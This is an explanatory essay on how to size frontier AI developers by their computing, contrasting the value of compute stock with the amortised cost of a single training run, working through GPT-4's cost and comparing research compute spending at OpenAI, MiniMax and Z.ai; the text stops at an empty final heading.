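# Measuring a frontier AI developer's capital: the stock of computing power and the cost of training one model

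## Two ways to size an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds AI models that are among the most capable at the time. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training is the long calculation that uses data to set those numbers. At the leading AI companies where a spending breakdown is available, chips and the computing time to run them make up more than half of the total, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI.

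People who want to know how big a frontier AI developer is tend to look at its computing, which they measure in two ways. Some add up the infrastructure available to the developer, counting the chips, the machines around them and the buildings. Others work out what the computing for one model cost. The results can differ by a factor of hundreds. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), while Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that the servers available to it cost about $1.6 billion. Both figures can be correct, because the smaller one is the price of using some machines for one job and the larger one is the price of buying many machines to keep.

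### The machines and their uses

An accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models. It does enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, and this arithmetic is most of what training or running a model involves. The leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

An accelerator works as part of a server, a computer that usually contains several accelerators, some ordinary processors to direct them, memory and network connections. Servers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators. Its processors draw over 100 kilowatts of electricity, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares with the needs of 100 American homes. A cluster is a group of servers connected by a network fast enough for their accelerators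 to work on one job together. A data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses one or more clusters, with their power supply and cooling.

Each of these layers costs money, so the price of a chip multiplied by the number of chips is much less than the cost of the whole installation. Epoch AI warns of this beside the cost figures in *AI Chip Sales*, its database of how many accelerators the main designers have sold.

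Developers use the machines in three ways. The first is experiments, in which researchers test new designs or data mixtures, often on small models, and train models that customers never see. The second is the final training run, which produces a model for release and includes both the long first stage of learning from a mass of data and the tuning that follows. The third is inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests.

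The same accelerator can do all three kinds of work, and a cluster that trained a model in the spring may run experiments in the summer. This is one reason the cost of a training run is a poor guide to the size of a developer's fleet. Patel and colleagues point out that AI laboratories and the big cloud companies have many more accelerators than they use for any single training run.

### Units of computing

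A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The two units are easy to mix up because their abbreviations look alike.

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 8-bit numbers (numbers written with eight binary digits). Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. As a rough rule, halving the number of digits doubles the speed, so a peak speed means little without its number format.

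Real workloads run below the peak speed because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a workload achieves. At an illustrative utilisation of 40%, an H100 performs about 790 trillion useful operations per second, or 6.8 × 10¹⁹ per day.

Most large developers have a mixture of chips, and a plain count would treat an old, slow chip as equal to a new one. The usual solution is to count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates the computing power available to the largest developers, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. For chips that cannot work with 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.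 Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100, based on the peak of 1,299 trillion operations per second listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

The H100-equivalent is a convenient but somewhat crude unit. It is based on specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. For example, the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules, calculates as fast as the H100 and counts as one full H100-equivalent. But it exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which can matter a good deal when thousands of chips train one model together.

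### Stock, flow and amortised cost

Economists distinguish a stock, which is a quantity on a given date, from a flow, which is a quantity over a period. The accelerators a developer can use on 31 December are a stock, and its spending on computing from January to December is a flow. Much of the confusion about the size of AI developers comes from comparing the two as if they were estimates of the same thing.

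A hypothetical example shows how the two measures connect. Suppose a developer pays $4 billion for a cluster on 1 January and expects it to last four years. For the first three months, it uses the whole cluster only to train one model.

The $4 billion is capital expenditure, which is money paid for a long-lived asset and counted in full at the time of payment. But the developer has not used up $4 billion by the end of March, because the cluster still has most of its life ahead of it. Accountants use depreciation to spread the price of an asset over the years of its use. The simplest method is straight-line depreciation, which applies the same charge every year. Here that is $1 billion a year, or $250 million a quarter.

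The model took up the cluster for three months out of 48, so its share of the price is

$4 billion × 3/48 = $250 million.

This is the amortised cost of the hardware for that run, one sixteenth of the purchase price. If the run had needed only half of the cluster, the charge would have been $125 million. The model cost $250 million, but the developer needed $4 billion before it could start.

The other $3.75 billion pays for fifteen more quarters of experiments, training runs and service to customers. But if the cluster stands idle for a month after the run, it loses about $83 million of its value, and no model's cost includes that loss.

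Better engineering lowers the cost of a training run but not the cost of the cluster. If the developer's engineers raise utilisation from 40% to 50%, the same run finishes in 2.4 months and costs $200 million, while the cluster still costs $4 billion. A falling cost per run is therefore weak evidence that a developer needs less capital.

The assumed four-year life is reasonable for frontier work. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. A 2.3-year life for the invented cluster would raise the charge to the model to $435 million, and a 4.5-year life would lower it to $222 million. Chips stay in service for other work after they drop out of frontier training, which supports assuming a longer life and a smaller charge. But a developer that buys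 a chip some time after its release gets fewer years of frontier use from it.

The charge can also vary from quarter to quarter. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) let the value of hardware fall as newer chips offer more computing for the same money. At their rate, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. The invented cluster would lose about $310 million in its first three months and about $92 million in the last three months of its fourth year. A run on new machines therefore costs more than an identical run on old ones. This method is closer to how the market values chips than straight-line depreciation is, but the straight-line charge is simple enough to check in your head.

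Cottier and colleagues found that, for real frontier models, buying the hardware cost ten to a hundred times as much as the amortised cost of the training run. The factor of sixteen in the example is towards the lower end of that range. They recommend using amortised cost to study the long-term economics of training and deploying models, and purchase cost to judge barriers to entry and financial risk.

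A developer that rents its computing pays an hourly fee for each chip instead of depreciating a purchase. The owner tries to set that fee high enough to cover depreciation, electricity and a profit. Renting lets a developer train the model without having $4 billion, because a cloud company has already spent that money and carries the risk that the chips lose their value early.

### From one run to a commitment

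Between the cost of a run and the value of a fleet lie several other measures in common use. The invented developer can illustrate them if its first year goes on as follows. After the three-month training run it gives the cluster over to experiments for six months, and then to serving customers for three. Throughout the year it also rents a second cluster to serve customers, for $700 million; that cluster cost its owner $2 billion. In December it signs a $10 billion contract for capacity in a data centre that will open two years later. Leaving out electricity and staff, and valuing machines at their purchase price, the measures come out like this:

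- Final-run cost is $250 million, and it is the figure for anyone asking what it would take to repeat the run with the method already known and the machines already at hand.
- Research compute spending is $750 million, because it adds the six months of experiments to the final run, and it tells us what the developer spends in a year on finding and making new models.
- Total yearly compute spending is $1.7 billion, which takes in the computing for customers as well and is the annual bill that revenue and investors have to cover.
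- Owned stock is $4 billion, the part of the machinery that belongs to the developer or its parent company, and it answers the question of how much capital they have tied up in chips that may lose their value.
- Compute stock is $6 billion, since it includes everything the developer can use on a given date whoever owns it, and it is the best of the six for judging how much computing the developer could turn to a new project.
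- Compute commitments are $10 billion, the sum of its contracts for future capacity, and they indicate how large the developer plans to become and how much it will owe if those plans go wrong.

Epoch AI notes that, as of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Their owned stock is therefore very small compared with their compute stock, and ranking developers by what they own would put these two leading companies near the bottom. Google DeepMind's parent company owns a vast number of accelerators, but it rents many of them to other firms and uses others for its own business, and DeepMind has no access to those. Counting Google's whole fleet as DeepMind's would greatly overstate the laboratory's size.

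Cloud companies run some developers' models for their own customers and share the revenue with the developers. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether to count these chips in the developer's total, partly because the developer may be unable to switch them to research.

Yearly spending also depends on how hardware purchases are counted. The $1.7 billion above includes $1 billion of depreciation on the developer's own cluster. Counting cash instead would put the full $4 billion in the first year, for a total of $4.7 billion, and nothing for that cluster in the next three years. A developer that rents everything shows no such jump, so comparing an owner's cash spending with a renter's annual bill exaggerates the owner's size in the year it buys and understates it later.

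Commitments need the most care because they are often the largest figures reported. The invented developer cannot yet train anything on the capacity it has contracted for, so the $10 billion does not belong in its compute stock. The contract is not yet an expense either. It will turn into yearly spending gradually after the data centre opens, and adding the contract to those annual bills would count the same dollars twice.

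## The cost of a final training run

Developers of leading models rarely publish what a final training run cost, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. An estimator works out how many chip-hours the run took (one chip-hour is one accelerator working for one hour) and then puts a price on them. Cottier and colleagues described three ways to do this in 2024. The first counts the value the hardware lost during the run, plus the cost of electricity. The second uses the rent a cloud company would have charged. The third also includes earlier experiments and researchers' pay, so it gives the cost of developing the model rather than of the run alone.

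### Lost value and electricity

The calculation begins with the price of one chip and its share of the machinery around it:

purchase cost per chip = price of the chip × server factor × network factor

Cottier and colleagues calculated the server factor by dividing the price of an eight-chip Nvidia server by the price of eight individual chips. The ratio was 1.54, 1.69 and 1.66 for three generations of chips, and they used the average, 1.64, wherever they had no server price. The network factor is 1.23, because the cables and switches between servers account for about 19% of the cost of a large cluster, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.19) ≈ 1.23.

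Next comes the age of the chip:

value at the start of the run = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

The 0.14 comes from earlier research on GPU prices, which found that the computing power a dollar buys grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude, or 38%, a year. A chip's age is counted from 90 days after it went on the market, to allow for delivery, regardless of when the developer bought it.

The run then bears the value that disappears while it lasts:

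hardware cost of the run = value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.322 is 0.14 × ln 10, the yearly rate at which the value is falling when the run begins. The value falls along a curve, so this straight-line shortcut slightly overstates the loss. For a run of a full year, it gives a loss of 32% instead of 28%. The error is smaller for most runs, which are much shorter. The shortcut requires only the total number of chip-hours, which is often easier to find than the number of chips and the duration separately.

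Electricity is a plain multiplication:

electricity cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power in kilowatts × share of rated power drawn × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

GPUs draw 75% of their rated power, and Google's TPUs draw 43%. Cooling and power distribution add 10% to power use at the largest cloud companies and 25% elsewhere.

At the time of the study, Google had never sold its TPUs, so they had no market price. Cottier and colleagues therefore made a low and a high estimate of their cost. For the low estimate, they took the estimated manufacturing cost of an H100 in its server, scaled it down to the TPU's speed, adjusted it for the TPU's earlier date and removed the server's share. This gives about $2,200 for the TPU v4 of 2021. For the high estimate, they used Nvidia chips of similar speed and date to judge what Google could have charged for the chip, and got about $12,100.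 They then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product), about $5,200. Using either estimate instead of the mean would change the hardware cost of a Google model by a factor of 2.3.

### Rent

The rental calculation is much shorter:

cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

The difficult step is choosing a cloud price. Cottier and colleagues matched each model with the cloud company its developer most likely used (Microsoft for OpenAI, Google for its own laboratories) and took prices from about two months before training began. They usually chose the price for a three-year commitment, even if the run lasted only weeks, because cloud companies had quoted them prices well below the public list and the three-year price seemed closest to what a large customer would pay.

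On average, estimates based on rents were about twice as high as those based on lost value plus electricity. Rent also has to cover the owner's profit, the building, the operating staff and the hours when nobody hires the chip, all of which the lost-value calculation leaves out. A developer that owns its machines avoids the profit margin but still has to pay for the building and the idle hours. The paper favors the lost-value method for frontier models, whose developers usually own their hardware or have private rental agreements.

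The gap can be much wider than twofold when a developer makes its own chips. The lost-value estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is $30 million. AgentWiki, a reference site, lists $191 million for the same model, which agrees with the estimate that Stanford's 2024 AI Index based on cloud prices. Google pays roughly what it costs to make a TPU, while its cloud customers pay the market price.

### Experiments and staff

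For the full cost of development, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the chip-hours of the final run by a factor for everything before and around it, including failed attempts and evaluation. They put this factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. They then added staff:

staff cost = number of contributors × share of working time × yearly pay × years of development

Contributors are the people listed in the model's technical report. GPT-4's report lists 284, compared with 25 for GPT-3. For most models, the cost estimates assume that a typical contributor spent 20% of a working year on the model, and that a full year of work cost the employer $330,000, including shares in the company. With these median values, GPT-4's team cost about $19 million for each year of development.

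All of these inputs are uncertain, and the estimates cover only four models: GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, hardware 47–64% and electricity 2–6%. Excluding pay in company shares, the staff portion drops to 19–33%. Gemini Ultra has the highest staff portion, but it is probably unusual because its report names 941 contributors and its chips were cheap for their owner.

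### GPT-4 worked through

OpenAI has never disclosed the hardware it used to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a report on it that drew on many sources. Details probably taken from that report appear in anonymous summaries such as Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, which gives about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses the same duration. Cottier and colleagues do not give their chip count, but assuming 25,000 chips and 95 days produces results close to theirs.

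The run takes 25,000 × 95 × 24 = 57 million chip-hours. An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, so with its share of server and network it cost

$15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600,

and 25,000 of them cost about $770 million. Training ended in August 2022 and therefore began around May. By the 90-day rule the A100 was then 1.75 years old, and its value had dropped to

$30,600 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.75) ≈ $17,400.

The loss during the run was

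$17,400 × (57,000,000 ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 ≈ $36.5 million.

Assuming that each chip and its part of the server had a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts and that electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, both reasonable round figures for the time, we can estimate the cost of powering the run. If the hardware drew 75% of its rated power and overhead added 10%, the run used about 38 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $3 million. This brings the total to just under $40 million. Cottier and colleagues give $40 million for the run and $800 million for buying the hardware.

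The ratio of twenty has two causes. The chips had already lost 43% of their purchase price before training began, and the method assigns that loss to earlier workloads. They then lost 8.4% of their remaining value during the 95 days. The share of the purchase price assigned to the run is therefore 0.57 × 0.084 = 0.048, or about one twentieth.

At a rent of $1 per chip-hour, 57 million chip-hours would cost $57 million. Metaverse Imagen gives $63 million at the same price, which implies a slightly longer run. The $79 million in AgentWiki implies a rent of about $1.40 per chip-hour for 57 million chip-hours. Lost value and electricity come to only $0.69 per chip-hour.

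The $40 million estimate may be too low. The method assumes that chips lose value only because newer ones are better, so a new A100 and a two-year-old one should be worth the same. The formula gives a value of about $8,500 for the bare chip in May 2022, but the price list in the same paper shows A100s selling for $12,500 that year. Starting from the market price would raise the hardware cost of the run from $36.5 million to about $53 million.

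Larger figures for GPT-4 usually cover more than the final training run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost at "more than $100 million", according to AlgeriaTech, a news site. That fits the full cost of development better than the cost of the run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware cost $90 million over the whole development. If hardware was 47–64% of the total, the total was $140–190 million. The *Report on frontier model training* bases its estimate of half a billion dollars on what the company spent. Its evidence includes leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on computing and data in 2022. Some of that money must have gone to other work, so half a billion looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

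| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hardware value and electricity, final run | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Rent for the final run at $1 per chip-hour | $63 million | Metaverse Imagen |
| Rent for the final run at about $1.40 per chip-hour | $79 million | AgentWiki |
| Lost hardware value over the whole development, without staff | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
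| Not specified | more than $100 million | Altman, in AlgeriaTech |
| Total cost, inferred largely from company spending | $500 million | *Report on frontier model training* |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

### Growth up to 2024

Cottier and colleagues were more interested in the trend in training costs than in the cost of any one model. They started from Epoch AI's database of notable models, where 276 entries from October 2015 to the end of 2023 had an estimate of training computation. They kept the 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by computation when they came out. They also collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of accelerator, of which 52 were purchase prices and 90 were rental prices.

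A log-linear fit to the 41 costs gives growth by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), or a doubling about every nine months. Pricing the chips by rent or by purchase cost gives a factor of 2.5 in both cases, so the trend hardly depends on the pricing method. The growth rate also barely changes with the rate of depreciation, although lowering that rate from 0.14 to 0.10 reduces the individual costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increases them by 10%.

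Excluding the models trained on Google's TPUs raises growth to about 3.0 a year, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. The headline number therefore depends partly on a guess about what Google pays for its own hardware.

Other estimates of the trend are still in circulation. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes the paper's first version, covered 45 models and gave the same central figure, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found faster growth, about 0.5 orders of magnitude (3.2 times) a year, for systems published from 2009 to 2022.

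Under the lost-value method, the cost of a final run is on average 44% accelerators, 29% other server components, 17% networking between servers and 9% electricity. These shares exclude staff, experiments, the data-centre building and the purchase of training data.

If the cost grows 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it reaches about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. The paper's well-known projection that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 comes from this calculation. The projection was imprecise, since the ends of the confidence interval give $560 million and $2.3 billion for the same date. Some in the industry expected billion-dollar runs sooner. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year.

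### Runs of 2025 and 2026

No published estimate bears out Amodei's timing. The most expensive model in Epoch AI's cost table is Grok 4, which xAI (the developer now known as SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. The table follows the lost-value method and gives costs in 2023 dollars. A selection from it, with the cost per unit of computation worked out in the last column, shows how far costs had moved by then:

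| Model | Release | Computation (FLOP) | Cost of final run | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | $6.50 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $3 million | $1.20 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $1.90 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $0.60 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $1.30 |
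| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $1.00 |

Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the computation used for training grew about 1,600-fold, while its cost grew about 250-fold because each dollar bought more computation. Google's PaLM and Gemini Ultra, which were trained on TPUs, appear cheap for their time. Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much computation as GPT-4 but cost less, so ranking models by cost can give a different order from ranking them by computation.

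Epoch AI explains the figure for Grok 4 in a separate calculation, which puts the run at 246 million H100-hours and the rent at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, for a median cost of $490 million. Adding the hardware's lost value to the cost of electricity also gives $490 million. Cottier and colleagues found a twofold gap between these methods, but there is no such gap here, presumably because an H100 rent of about $2 is little more than depreciation and electricity. The agreement doesn't confirm the number of hours, though, since both calculations use the same 246 million. Epoch AI derived those hours from what xAI had said about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how much more training Grok 4 received. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

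OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, probably cost a little less. Epoch AI estimates that it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges, which each run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, gives about $390 million. The three low ends give $130 million and the three high ends $1.2 billion, but all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

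OpenAI used less computation to train its next major model, GPT-5, than it had used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much computation as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for its first stage of training if that pattern had held. But many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing for its size, and OpenAI turned to improving models in later stages of training.

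Other developers spent far less than the record. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI, which quotes this remark, estimates that training the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $36 million to $68 million at $1.00 to $1.90 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Anthropic told Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The billion-dollar projection is for the world's most expensive run, but a developer could compete at the frontier in early 2025 with a run costing a tenth of that maximum.

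OpenAI returned to larger training runs with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that Astra had the highest estimate of training computation in Epoch AI's database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to what GPT-5 would have used if it had followed the old pattern.

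Grok 4's cost per FLOP gives a rough estimate of $920 million for training Astra. Astra was trained on newer chips, and if the computing a dollar buys kept growing by 38% a year after Grok 4, the estimate falls to about $630 million. The 2024 trend line reaches $830 million in September 2026, between the two estimates. In July 2025 it was at about $305 million, well below Grok 4's cost.

The projection has held up well, although no published estimate has yet crossed a billion dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run over time, using Epoch AI's data. As of July 2026, the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. A more expensive run may well be missing from the data. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models have no computation figure, including many of the newest leading ones, and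 none of the seven highest known figures belongs to Anthropic. The estimates also depend on the method. If rents for Astra's chips were still twice the value the chips lost, as rents were on average before 2024, pricing its run by rent would already put the cost at a billion dollars.

### Sources of error

The cost of a final training run is hard to estimate mainly because developers keep the inputs secret, and they have become more secretive since 2023. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training duration, dataset size or the number of parameters (the values set during training) for several of their largest models. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database, 860 have a chip count, 558 a training duration and only 225 a cost.

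When chip-hours are unknown, an estimator can work back from the amount of computation:

chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods. On A100s, which have a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 62 million chip-hours at 30% utilisation and 37 million at 50%. At $0.69 per chip-hour, the run would cost $43 million at 30% and $26 million at 50%. Metaverse Imagen puts the actual utilisation at 32–36% and attributes part of the shortfall to frequent failures, after which OpenAI had to restart from a saved copy of the model.

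The amount of computation may itself be a guess. If the developer publishes the size of the model and of its data, a standard formula estimates the computation as FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model reads. If it publishes neither, Epoch AI can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose computation is known, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This method overestimates an efficient developer's computation, and therefore its costs, because it treats good scores as evidence of more computation. Comparing only models of similar efficiency reduces this error but does not remove it.

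Cottier and colleagues calculated 90% intervals for their results by varying all the inputs at once. For a model trained on GPUs, the true cost of the run may be 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. For TPUs, the interval is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate. Purchase costs are more certain, at 0.5 to 2 times the estimate for GPUs, because they do not depend on how long the run lasted. Epoch AI rates the estimate of GPT-4's computation "Speculative", meaning it could be off by a factor of up to 31 in either direction. That seems too pessimistic for the cost, since Altman's remark and the leaked details point to the same range.

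Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with actual costs for only two models, both small by present standards. The final training run of BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, cost about $1.2 million if the project's grant is divided in proportion to energy use. They had estimated $0.8 million from lost value and $2 million from rents. For OPT-175B, Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $0.7 million from lost value and $1.5 million from rents. The lost-value estimate was too low both times. Two cases are weak evidence, but they agree with the evidence from A100 prices that this method tends to underestimate costs.

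Reinforcement learning is a newer source of error. In this stage, which follows pretraining (the long first stage), the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. Up to 2023 the stage used little computing, so leaving it out made estimates only slightly too low. For Grok 4, xAI used as much computing on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), so leaving it out would halve the estimate. Reinforcement learning is also harder to measure from outside, because the formula based on parameters and tokens does not cover the computing used to produce the model's attempts, and developers seldom say how many attempts there were. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, from o1 to o3, Epoch AI could only assume that the further training took between 1% and 30%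 of the computing used to train the underlying model.

The cost of those reasoning models also depends on whether the base model is included. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which it had already trained and released. Suppose a base model costs $50 million and training it further into a reasoning model costs another $10 million. The reasoning model costs $10 million to a developer that already has the base and $60 million to one that starts from nothing. If a developer derives five models from the same base, it spends $100 million in all, but adding up five models at $60 million each gives $300 million because it counts the base five times.

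Published sources differ in how they count a base model's training when another model is derived from it. Epoch AI's database includes the base model's training in the derived model's computation but not in its training time, so dividing one by the other gives an impossibly high chip speed. Cottier and colleagues avoided double counting by excluding fine-tuned versions of models already on their list. For a developer's total over a year, it is safest to count each base model once and add only the extra training for the models derived from it.

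## Computing spent on research beyond the final run

Final training runs account for only a small part of a developer's spending on research compute. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs, unreleased models, and synthetic data. Synthetic data is training data that researchers generate with existing models, such as worked solutions to problems. The experiments include derisking runs, which test whether promising small-scale results hold at larger sizes before the developer commits to a final run.

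If a developer abandons a $100 million training run halfway through and starts again, the $50 million already spent counts as research compute spending, not as part of the final-run cost of the model it eventually releases.

Outsiders can't add up a company's experiments one by one, so estimators take its total spending on research computing and subtract the estimated cost of the final runs of its released models. They treat the remainder as spending on everything else, so an error in either figure also affects the remainder.

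### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI used this method on OpenAI's spending in 2024. OpenAI had shown investors figures that later reached *The Information* and *The New York Times*: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research computing, which it was amortising over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, which would put OpenAI's research computing costs in 2024 at $2 billion. Outsiders do not know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI combined them into a total of $5 billion.

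The final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025 cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of that total. GPT-4.5 accounted for roughly $390 million of this. The other models include GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o mini, the reasoning models from o1 to o3 and the video generator Sora Turbo.

Some estimates for single models are very uncertain. Sora Turbo's ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. But even 10²⁶ FLOP would cost only about $190 million at $1.90 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would raise the share spent on final runs to about 13%. If GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, the top of its range, the share would be only about 26%.

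The $5 billion is uncertain too. The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were forecasts. If OpenAI was spreading its research computing over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would be 8%. However, Epoch AI compared the figures with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its heavy losses, and found them consistent with a compute bill of around $6 billion.

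The $3 billion that OpenAI labelled as training is six times the cost of the final runs. A "training cost" in a company's accounts or a news report may therefore cover far more than training the models people can use.

OpenAI's research spending was about ten times the cost of its final runs, far above the multiple of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used for developing a single model. OpenAI's total also includes spending on basic research and on projects that led to no release.

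### MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI might have been an exception, or 2024 an unusual year. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, made it possible to check by disclosing their spending on research computing in the documents for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. They also publish most of their models, which makes the final runs easier to estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the companies' research computing spending with the estimated cost of their final runs.

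A developer pays for most of the computing behind a model some months before releasing it. Denain and Wu therefore matched each company's spending over twelve months with the models it released over the twelve months starting one quarter later.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Period of model releases | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
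| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, in dollars | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

Final runs accounted for less than half of the spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the computation used to train each model, which they took from Epoch AI's database for most models. Where a developer had published too little for a precise figure, they estimated a 90% interval. If a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once. They then converted the computation to chip-hours, as in the estimates for GPT-4, and multiplied those by a rental price.

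They assumed that both companies trained on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. They put utilisation at 15–35% for pretraining and for fine-tuning on example answers. This is lower than the usual range for large runs because the H800 has less bandwidth than the H100. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

Take an illustrative run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are a utilisation of 22.9% and a price of $2.12. The run needs

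3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.229 × 3,600) ≈ 3.7 million chip-hours,

and at $2.12 an hour it costs about $7.8 million. With 35% utilisation and the lowest price, it would cost $3.6 million. With 15% utilisation and the highest price, it would cost $16.9 million. The assumptions about utilisation and price alone can therefore change the result almost fivefold.

Denain and Wu estimated this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn inputs to see the spread of the results. The inputs followed log-normal distributions, in which high values can lie further from the middle than low ones, and the ends of the ranges for utilisation and price marked the 10th and 90th percentiles. Each repetition applied the same utilisation and price to every model. If H800s were cheap to rent in 2025, they were presumably cheap for every run. Separate draws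 for each model would let high and low errors cancel out, making the total look more certain than it is.

Reinforcement learning needs its own utilisation figure, because the model spends much of this stage generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. The study gives inconsistent ranges for this figure, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Suppose the run above also had 3 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, a tenth as much as the rest of the run. This stage would add $1.8 million to the cost at the midpoint of the first range and $5.7 million at the midpoint of the second. The choice of range has little effect on models with light reinforcement learning, but it could easily dominate the cost estimate for a model like Grok 4.

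### How far to trust the shares

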